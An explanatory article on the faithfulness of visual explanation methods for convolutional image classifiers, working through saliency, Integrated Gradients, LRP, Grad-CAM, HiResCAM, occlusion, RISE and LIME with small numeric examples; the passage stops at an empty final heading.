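# Faithfulness of visual explanations of convolutional network decisions

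## What it means for a visual explanation to be faithful

A visual explanation of a convolutional network is a picture that marks the parts of an image, or the units inside the network, that produced the network's output. Convolutional networks (CNNs) are neural networks that sort images into classes using millions of learned numbers. The widely used ResNet-50 has over 23 million, according to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023). A person cannot tell from those numbers why a photograph was classified as "boat", so researchers draw pictures, most often a heatmap laid over the photograph. The picture is faithful if the parts it marks are the parts the output depends on. People easily confuse this with whether those parts look sensible to a person, which is a separate question.

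### From pixels to a score

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. ResNet-50 usually takes 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer holds a set of small filters, each a block of learned weights a few pixels wide. The network slides each filter over the image, and at every position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero. The responses of one filter over all positions form its feature map, and researchers call the filter a unit or channel.

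The second layer does the same to the stack of feature maps from the first, and so on through dozens of layers, as the grids shrink. By the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the photograph has become 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. The network averages each map to a single number, then computes a weighted sum of the averages for each class, which is the class's logit, or raw score. A final formula turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so the probability of "boat" can rise merely because the logit for "aeroplane" fell.

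Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write such a network as one nested formula. With three layers it reads:

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the image, each W holds a layer's weights, each b holds its biases, and φ sets negative values to zero. The formula's gradient lists, for each input number, the rate at which the logit changes when that number rises slightly and everything else stays fixed. One backward pass through the layers computes the whole list, which is why many explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, start from gradients. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may not show what would happen if a whole region of the image disappeared.

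An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to one output. Importance is hard to define because there are thousands of pixels and only one output to account for, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, infinitely many maps would add up correctly. Most researchers rely on the causal intuition that removing an important region should lower the score. Removing a region in this way is called ablation, and it needs a baseline, which is a replacement value, such as black or a blur, that represents the region's absence. A drop in the score may then come from the missing region or from the odd look of the replacement, and it is hard to tell which.

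### The boat and the water

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a prediction) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). The paper is about natural language processing, but the same distinction applies to visual explanations.

The best-known illustration comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared a CNN with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image patterns statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs with 20 kinds of object, both did reasonably well on boats, with an average precision of 77% for the CNN and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier. The CNN's heatmap highlighted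 the silhouette of the boat, while the Fisher vector heatmap highlighted the water, and sails that rose in front of the horizon counted against "boat". When the image showed a shipwreck on dry land, its outline still counted towards "boat" in the CNN, but the Fisher vector classifier classified it as "aeroplane".

The water map correctly explained a bad classifier, though most people would look at it and conclude that the explanation had failed. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) retells the case and points out that such a classifier will fail to recognize a boat on a trailer.

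The heatmap alone could not have proved this, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited images to test the class "horse". About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright watermark. When they removed the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the watermark hardly changed the CNN's output. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate on horses (80.5% and 81.6%), so the test scores had not revealed the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on the watermark. The CNN used similar shortcuts for other classes. It recognised some aeroplanes by the strips of padding that made the photographs square, which were mostly plain blue for aeroplanes.

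Localisation measures how well a map agrees with a region that people have marked. If that region is a box drawn around the boat, the water map scores badly even though it is faithful, while a map that traced the hull would score well and be false. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a milder version of this problem in breast scans, using a vision transformer (a different architecture from a CNN). Most of the class-specific methods they tried highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but the maps differed substantially in how well they predicted the model's loss of confidence when the highlighted areas were masked. They add that faithfulness is relative to the learned model, not to the medical task. A map can therefore be faithful to a classifier that performs poorly.

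*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) stresses that plausibility varies with the viewer, and a plausible but unfaithful picture can mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and not need one. They also distrust usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever a language model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be unfaithful.

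Stability is the degree to which maps stay the same between two networks or two nearly identical images. One common measure, maximum sensitivity, is how much a map changes when the input changes very slightly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses this measure and treats lower values as better. Some stability is reasonable to expect where the network's behaviour hardly changes. But stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a "map" that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable. Some networks also change their answer abruptly, and a faithful map then has to change abruptly too.

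An explanation simpler than the network loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose instead to assess how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs.

### When either patch is enough

Even complete knowledge of a network may not settle which patch of an image was important. Suppose the score is f = max(a, b), where a and b are the strengths of the evidence in two patches. Both equal 1, and covering a patch sets its value to 0. Covering either patch alone leaves the score at 1, but covering both reduces it to 0. If the score were min(a, b) instead, covering either patch alone would reduce it to 0.

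| Patches left visible | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Under max, neither patch is necessary, because covering either one leaves the score unchanged, but each is sufficient, because showing it alone gives the full score. Under min, each patch is necessary and neither is sufficient. For the max image, a researcher who covers the patches one at a time would therefore report that neither matters, while one who shows them one at a time would report that each accounts for the full score.

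A map has only one number per patch to express all this. Wang and colleagues list two rules that many researchers want a map to obey. The numbers should add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score, and interchangeable patches should get equal numbers. Those rules give each patch ½ under both max and min, so the two maps are identical even though the functions behave in opposite ways when a patch disappears. Gradients do no better here, since with a = 1 and b = 0.99 the gradient of max puts everything on the first patch.

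*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity for any model. A set of features is sufficient if keeping its values and replacing the rest with random draws from a reference distribution leaves the average output within a small tolerance ε of the original. It is necessary if replacing the set brings the output within ε of the model's output when none of the image is left. A sufficient set is not necessary whenever the rest of the image also contains important features, as in the max case.

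Real CNNs do behave like this on some images. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch was enough for the right class, yet removing it did not lower the CNN's confidence. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for such patches systematically. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 squares and looked for the smallest groups of squares that kept at least 90% of the original confidence of VGG, a CNN from 2014. For 80% of the images, ten squares or fewer were enough. It is less clear how often an image has two separate sufficient regions. In their most thorough search, 79% of images had only one region when no overlap was allowed, and 15% had two, but the paper contradicts these figures elsewhere by giving two as the most common number. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing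 the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, liken traditional CNNs to a logical OR over several small groups of patches. Transformers, and a newer convolutional design called ConvNeXt, build their decisions jointly from many parts.

The pixels that are sufficient for a network's decision can also look meaningless to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), the CNN Inception v3 needed on average only 9% of an image's pixels to stay at least 90% confident, and those pixels often clustered along the image's borders.

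A set of pixels that is sufficient, meaning enough on its own to keep the class, can also be fragile. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels that ResNet-50 classified as "ladybug", the same class as the full photograph. Adding at most twenty more pixels from that photograph changed the classification to "eft", a young newt. Whether a set is sufficient also depends on whether the explanation is for the class alone or for the confidence too. In a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels kept the class, but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. Across two CNNs and one transformer, about 4% of an image was enough on average to keep the class. A set that was also necessary, and that reproduced the original confidence, took about 53%.

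### Pruning makes a different network

Pruning removes weights from a network, usually to make it smaller and faster. Unstructured pruning zeroes single weights, while structured pruning removes whole units. Cheng and colleagues describe unstructured pruning as multiplying the weights W by a mask M of zeros and ones, with a limit on the number of ones. According to *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025), removing single weights leaves irregular gaps that ordinary hardware cannot easily exploit, while removing units leaves a compact network but makes high sparsity harder to reach. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) describes the usual sequence as training the network, pruning it, and then fine-tuning it, which means training the surviving weights further to recover lost accuracy.

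The figures need care. Network sparsity is the share of weights removed, so at 90% sparsity one weight in ten survives. The compression rate of that same network is 10 in some papers and 10% in others, as Cheng and colleagues record. Shares of units and shares of weights differ too. Removing half the filters in every layer leaves only about a quarter of the weights in most layers, because each surviving filter also loses half its inputs. (The sparsity of a map is unrelated: it means that the importance sits on few pixels.)

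A pruned network computes a different function, which has its own correct explanation. In the earlier example f = max(a, b), pruning the branch that carries b leaves f = a. Both networks give the same score on the photograph where both patches equal 1. Neither patch was necessary in the old network, but in the new one the first patch is necessary and the second is irrelevant. A map that moved entirely onto the first patch after pruning would therefore be correct, even though it is unstable, and a map that stayed the same would be wrong.

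Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The pruned max shows how this assumption can mislead in practice. The two networks agree on the test photographs, but they would give different outputs for an image with a = 0 and b = 1. Pruning a unit that never responds to any image, however, does not change the output for any input, so there is no reason for a map over pixels to change.

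### What the different tests can answer

For an ordinary trained network, no one knows the correct explanation against which to check a map. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the central obstacle, because every test then measures a proxy for faithfulness, and the proxies can disagree. In the paper's example, a small CNN classified digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds. The plain gradient ranked first of three explanation methods on one measure of faithfulness and last on another.

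Each kind of test therefore checks something narrower than faithfulness. Proofs can establish whether a method obeys a stated rule for every network, or whether any method could. Replacing a network's learned weights with random ones tests whether the map depends on what the network learned. Deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore image regions in the order the map gives, check whether that order predicts changes in the output. Some researchers add a known clue to artificial data and check whether the map highlights it, although Hedström and colleagues warn that a trained network may not use the clue as intended.

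Pictures of what excites a unit inside the network can suggest what the unit responds to, and ablation or pruning can show whether a particular decision depends on it. Comparing maps before and after pruning measures how much they changed, but determining whether they should have changed requires separate evidence. User studies test whether seeing the maps helps people predict the network's behavior or catch its mistakes, which might happen even with unfaithful maps.

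## How the maps of important pixels are computed

Most of the dozens of published methods for computing attribution maps fall into a few families. Some send the network's output score backwards through the layers until every pixel has a value. Others stop at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps are small, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes, without using the network's internals. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference image to compare with, which path to take from the reference to the image, which altered images to try, and what quantity to pass from layer to layer. Every method involves at least one of these choices, so two people can get different maps for the same prediction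 without either making a mistake.

### The plain gradient

The simplest map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They begin with a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is S(I) = w·I + b. The importance of a pixel is easy to read off here, since it is just the size of the pixel's weight in w. A CNN is not linear, but close to a particular photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it:

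S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

This w is the gradient, which has three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and his co-authors drop the signs and keep the largest of the three:

M = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

A high value means a small change to that pixel would change the logit a lot. The value does not show whether the logit would rise or fall, because the signs have been discarded.

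Gradient maps usually look speckled, possibly because the network really does depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected instead that the gradient changes sharply between images that look identical, so they averaged the maps M of n noisy copies of the image x: M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise). They judged the maps clearest when the noise had a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range, and the map hardly changed beyond about 50 copies.

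A gradient also doesn't account for the pixel's value. In a linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the first input contributes w₁x₁ to the score, but its gradient is only w₁. Many methods therefore multiply the gradient by the pixel value, which gives a map known as gradient × input. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, a black pixel always gets an importance of 0, so the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. The multiplication can also carry sharp edges from the photograph into the map where the gradient has none, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

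### When the score has stopped rising

A tiny change to a feature may do nothing even when the feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula equals min(x, 1), so the score rises with x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Moving from the baseline to the input raises the score from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible for the whole change because it is the only input. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 0 there, and both maps would wrongly give x no importance. Something similar could happen in a photograph of a zebra, where one more stripe adds nothing to a score that the other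 stripes have already raised to its maximum.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors propose, collects the gradient at many points between the baseline and the input instead of at the input alone. For input number i, the formula is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, x′ is the baseline image, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the example, the point at α is 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by x − x′ = 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the score.

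A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. If the integral is exact, the values for all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they recommend checking that the sum is close to this difference and using more points if it is not. With 100 points, the example gives 0.98 instead of 1, because 49 of the points fall before the bend in the curve.

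The result depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline image that scores close to zero and contains no signal, and they use a black image for object recognition. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline for "elephant", traces of the microscope would appear in the map. An image of random noise would also work as a baseline, but they prefer black partly because it may show edges more cleanly, which concerns the map's appearance rather than its faithfulness.

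With a black baseline, as with gradient × input, black pixels in the photograph always get zero importance, even if the network relies on them, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero there. The images along the path are darker versions of the photograph, so each pixel's importance depends partly on how the network responds to very dim images, which may have little to do with how it responds to the original.

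Even with a fixed baseline, the attributions depend on the path from the baseline to the input. If the score is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), then x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full credit of 1. If the inputs are instead raised one at a time, the one raised second gets all the credit, because the score stays at 0 until it rises. Averaging over the two orders gives each input ½, which is its Shapley value, from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. A more practical difference is the amount of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so even a single order requires 10,000 runs of the network.

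### Guided Backpropagation

Integrated Gradients runs the ordinary backward pass many times, while Guided Backpropagation runs one backward pass and changes what happens at each ReLU. The signal that reaches a ReLU during the backward pass is the effect of that ReLU's output on the logit. An ordinary gradient lets the signal through if the ReLU's input was positive during the forward pass. If the input was negative, the ReLU's output was zero and a tiny change in the input would not have affected it, so the signal stops.

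Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had used another rule in their "deconvnet", which projects a unit's activity back onto the image. It runs the network's filters in reverse and lets a signal through a ReLU only if the signal itself is positive. Many CNNs also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. To reverse this step, the deconvnet stores the position of each maximum during the forward pass and sends the signal back to that position. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet differs from the gradient only in its rule at the ReLU.

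Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without max pooling, so there were no stored positions to use, and the deconvnet did not give recognisable pictures for the higher layers. They combined the two conditions. If z is the number that entered the ReLU and R is the signal coming down from above, Guided Backpropagation passes on:

R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

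The table shows what each rule passes on when the signal is +2 or −2.

| Number entering the ReLU (z) | Signal from above (R) | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through each layer, which produces much sharper maps than ordinary gradients do. But Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is no longer a true gradient, so a bright pixel doesn't mean that changing it would change the score by a known amount. Wang and colleagues note that neither guided backpropagation nor the deconvnet can identify negative influences on the output.

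Guided Backpropagation can also miss positive influences. In the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 0.5 is 1. Increasing x raises the score by reducing the ReLU's output, which is subtracted from the score. Because of that subtraction, the backward signal reaching the ReLU is −1. Ordinary backpropagation passes the −1 through and multiplies it by the −1 in front of x, which gives +1. Guided Backpropagation blocks the negative signal at the ReLU and returns 0, so it cannot show evidence that raises the score in this way.

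### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from an accounting idea. In Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the score f(x) is a quantity of "relevance" that the layers hand down to one another, and the total should be the same at every layer:

f(x) = … = Σ R(layer l + 1) = Σ R(layer l) = … = Σ R(pixels)

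A positive relevance at a pixel counts as evidence for the class, and a negative one as evidence against it.

The basic rule divides the relevance of each unit among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed during the forward pass. If input i has activation aᵢ and the weight from i to unit k is wᵢₖ, the contribution is aᵢwᵢₖ. Bach and colleagues note that the rule needs adapting for cases where the contributions add up to zero, since it divides by their sum. A common repair, the ε-rule, adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

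Rᵢ = Σₖ [aᵢwᵢₖ / (sₖ + ε·sign(sₖ))] × Rₖ, where sₖ = Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Suppose that unit k has a relevance of 2 and gets contributions of +3 and −1, which add up to 2. With ε = 0, the inputs get 2 × 3/2 = 3 and 2 × (−1)/2 = −1, and the total is still 2. If the contributions were +3 and −2.9, the denominator would be only 0.1, and the inputs would get 60 and −58. These still add up to 2, but the individual numbers are very large. With ε = 1 they shrink to about 5.5 and −5.3, and the total falls to about 0.2. So ε limits the size of the numbers but loses some relevance. Biases can also absorb relevance.

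More than one map can keep the total relevance constant. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that divides relevance according to the absolute size of each contribution. For contributions of +3 and −1, the inputs would receive 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2, but the second input would appear as evidence for the class even though it lowered the score. They reject this rule as unrealistic for many problems. Other rules are harder to choose between. The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, then multiplies the positive part by α and the negative part by −β, where α − β = 1. In the same example, α = 2 and β = 1 gives 4 and −2, while α = 1 and β = 0 gives 2 and 0.

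In practice, researchers mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* reports using the ε-rule, with ε = 1, for the final fully connected layer of a tissue-image classifier and the αβ-rule for its convolutional layers. Readers of an LRP heatmap therefore need to know which rule was used at each layer. The rules also depend on the network's structure, so two networks that compute the same function can get different maps, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed with a small example.

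LRP overlaps with gradient methods, though it looks quite different. According to Wang and colleagues, the ε-rule without its stabilising term gives the same map, up to a scaling factor, as gradient × input, which takes one backward pass and a multiplication. Sarpong and Commey limit this equivalence to ReLU networks without biases.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) turns the choice of rule into a choice of parameter settings. It describes the backward pass as a game between two players who move from unit to unit, starting at the output and ending at the pixels. The probability of moving to an input corresponds to that input's share of the relevance. With the default settings, the game reproduces the αβ-rule exactly on ReLU networks. One parameter, the temperature τ, controls how unevenly a unit divides its relevance by making each share proportional to c^(1/τ), where c is the input's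 contribution. For two positive contributions of 3 and 1, the shares are 75% and 25% at τ = 1 and 90% and 10% at τ = ½, and they move towards equality at higher temperatures.

Another parameter sets what the paper calls risk aversion. The method assumes some noise in the image and estimates how much each unit's response would vary because of it. It then subtracts a multiple of that variation from the response before checking whether the unit is active. A unit whose response was only slightly above zero, relative to the noise, no longer passes relevance down. Both parameters work on CNNs such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, although the paper's main result is about localisation on a vision transformer. Users can adjust them to aim for a tighter or steadier map, but the network computes the same function at every temperature, so nothing in the network determines which temperature is right.

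### CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

The methods described so far trace the score back to the pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM) and the methods derived from it stop at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, explain this choice as a compromise, because the units there respond to fairly meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still preserve where those things are in the image. Fully connected layers lose that information.

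CAM needs a network like ResNet-50, in which the last feature maps go through global average pooling and then one linear layer. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), let Z be the number of positions, and let wₖ be the weight from channel k to the class. Leaving out the bias, the logit is:

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

Both steps are sums, so their order does not matter:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ]

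The CAM map consists of the values of the expression in square brackets, one per position. Their average is the logit, so each value shows how much its position raised or lowered the logit. But a network with a different ending has to be rebuilt and retrained before CAM can be used. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raised VGG-16's classification error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%. The map would also explain the rebuilt network rather than the original.

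Grad-CAM avoids the rebuilding. It takes the gradient of the logit with respect to each feature map and averages it over all positions, which gives one weight per channel. It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM works for any CNN whose output has a gradient, including networks that generate captions. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values from the map to keep only the regions that count towards the class. They expect negative regions to belong to other classes in the picture.

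Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging. Their own method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and only then adds up the channels:

H = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication position by position. An example with one channel and four positions shows the difference. Let the activations be [[2, 0], [0, 4]] and the gradients [[3, 0], [0, −1]], and suppose that one linear layer without a bias produces the logit. The gradients are then that layer's weights, so the logit is 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

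| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | |
| Grad-CAM: activation × average gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| HiResCAM: activation × own gradient | 6 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2 |

Grad-CAM peaks at the bottom right, where the activation lowers the logit from 6 to 2. HiResCAM gives [[6, 0], [0, −4]], which sums to the logit. When one linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, the network computes the logit by adding the products of weight and activation, plus a bias. The HiResCAM map consists of these products, so it always sums to the logit minus the bias.

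The two methods give the same map when global average pooling comes before the linear layer. Pooling weights every position equally, so the gradient of the logit with respect to channel k is wₖ/Z at every position, and averaging it changes nothing. Suppose the same activations, [[2, 0], [0, 4]], go through pooling and then a weight of 2. The gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 everywhere, and both methods give [[1, 0], [0, 2]], which adds up to the logit of 3. CAM gives this map multiplied by four, but the difference disappears when the software rescales the colours.

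Grad-CAM therefore produces the map [[1, 0], [0, 2]] for both networks. The map is right for the network with pooling, where the bottom-right position adds 2 to the logit, but wrong for the network without pooling, where that position subtracts 4. Ordinary ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end in pooling and one linear layer, so the objection does not apply to them as long as the map comes from the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to make Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce different maps. VGG-16 differs because several fully connected layers follow its last convolutional layer. Its gradient depends on which ReLUs are active, the map's values need not add up to the logit, and Draelos and Carin do not claim their guarantee for either method. In this case HiResCAM is much like gradient × input applied to feature maps instead of pixels, and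 it can miss a saturated cause in the same way.

All these maps are coarse. Each of the 7 by 7 positions in ResNet-50's last feature maps corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Software enlarges and smooths the grid into soft blobs, whose outlines come from the smoothing rather than the network. Each position also depends on a much larger area of the photograph than its own square, because every earlier layer has mixed in some of the surroundings. So even HiResCAM's guarantee applies only to positions in the last feature maps, not to individual pixels.

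Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation picture to get finer detail, and call the product Guided Grad-CAM. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it showed the cat's stripes and pointed ears when the class was "tiger cat". But the fine detail comes entirely from Guided Backpropagation, which can produce convincing pictures even from a network with random weights.

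### Drawing the channels as images

CAM adds up the channels to get one number per position. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, instead turns every channel of a layer into a small colour image before adding them up. The procedure sends a single channel's activations backwards to the pixels. Without further changes, the result would be the gradient of half the sum of the channel's squared activations, which would look like noise. One reason is that CNNs shrink their feature maps by skipping positions, and the backward pass has to fill those positions with zeros, which can leave a regular grid pattern.

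Shu therefore inserts a correction between the stages of the network. It subtracts the mean from each plane of the backward signal, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The network's own weights stay frozen. Shu trains only the scales and offsets, for 10,000 steps, so that a weighted sum of all the channel images reproduces the original photograph as closely as possible. For a particular class, the images Vₖ then go together with the same weights that CAM uses:

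X̂ = Σₖ wₖVₖ

This let Shu add up the channels with positive weights and those with negative weights separately, whereas an ordinary heatmap merges them. He found that each sum still contained the whole scene, both object and background. When he combined the two, much of the shared background cancelled out and the foreground stood out. A CAM map shows only this combined result.

The values in these reconstructions do not add up to the logit, and the corrections were trained to reproduce the photograph, not to predict what the classifier would do if part of the photograph were missing. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the reconstructions scored 0.42 on a measure of structural similarity to the original, compared with 0.05 for the uncorrected backward signal. This is good evidence that the channels still contain information about the scene, but not that the class score depends on that information.

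### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion requires no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Written as a drop in the output, the importance of position p is:

D(p) = f(x) − f(x with a grey square at p)

Covering a Pomeranian's face in one photograph sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. Zeiler and Fergus compared maps of these probability changes with the activity of the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer, and found that they did not always match. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A feature map can therefore be strongly active without the decision depending on it.

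Occlusion takes more computing time than Grad-CAM. A square 32 pixels wide that moves in steps of 8 pixels across a photograph of 224 by 224 has 25 × 25 = 625 positions, and each requires a run of the network. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the score to stay high, while a large one blurs the map. Zeiler and Fergus recorded a probability, while Grad-CAM explains a logit, so the two maps can differ simply because they describe different outputs.

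Occlusion covers one region at a time, so it misses causes that can stand in for each other. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) covers many regions at once, at random. It generates N masks, usually from coarse random grids with softened edges, multiplies the image by each mask, and runs the network on every result. The importance of a pixel is the average score of the images in which the pixel was visible:

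RISE(p) ≈ (1/(N·q)) Σᵢ f(x ⊙ mᵢ) × mᵢ(p)

Here mᵢ(p) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel p visible, 0 if it hides it, and between 0 and 1 at the mask's softened edges. The average visibility of a pixel is q. Thousands of masks are typical. With too few, the map is noisy because each pixel's average also depends on which other pixels happened to be visible.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also hides random parts, but it fits a simple model to the results. It first divides the photograph into patches of similar colour. Each altered image then becomes a list z of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every visible patch. LIME looks for the linear function that best predicts the network's scores from these lists, by choosing the numbers β that minimise:

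Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ]²

The weight π(z) is larger for images that resemble the original, and βⱼ is the importance of patch j. Usually an extra penalty keeps the number of patches in the explanation small.

The earlier functions max(a, b), where either patch is enough, and min(a, b), where both are needed, show how differently these methods treat the same network. This example adds a third patch, c, that has no effect on the score, and assumes that each patch is visible in half of the masks and that LIME weights all masks equally.

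| Method | max: patch a or b | max: patch c | min: patch a or b | min: patch c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Occlusion again finds no important patch in the max network, while RISE and LIME both pick out a and b. RISE also gives the irrelevant patch c a value of 0.75, because a or b is visible in three quarters of the masks that show c. A RISE value well above zero therefore does not mean that a patch matters, and only the differences between values are informative. LIME correctly gives c zero, but its maps for the max and min networks are identical, with ½ for both a and b. The two LIME fits differ only in β₀, which is ¼ for max and −¼ for min and does not appear on the map.

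LIME's result also depends on π. If π gives weight only to the full image and the images with a single patch hidden, the best linear function reproduces the occlusion values exactly, which are 0 for max and 1 for min. Giving more weight to heavily masked images moves the result away from these values. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that if LIME samples only a small neighbourhood, it may stay in the flat part of the function and miss a saturated cause, as the gradient does. This concern applies to small changes in pixel values. When LIME hides a whole patch, the single-input function min(x, 1) drops from 1 to 0, and LIME finds the cause.

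### From numbers to colours

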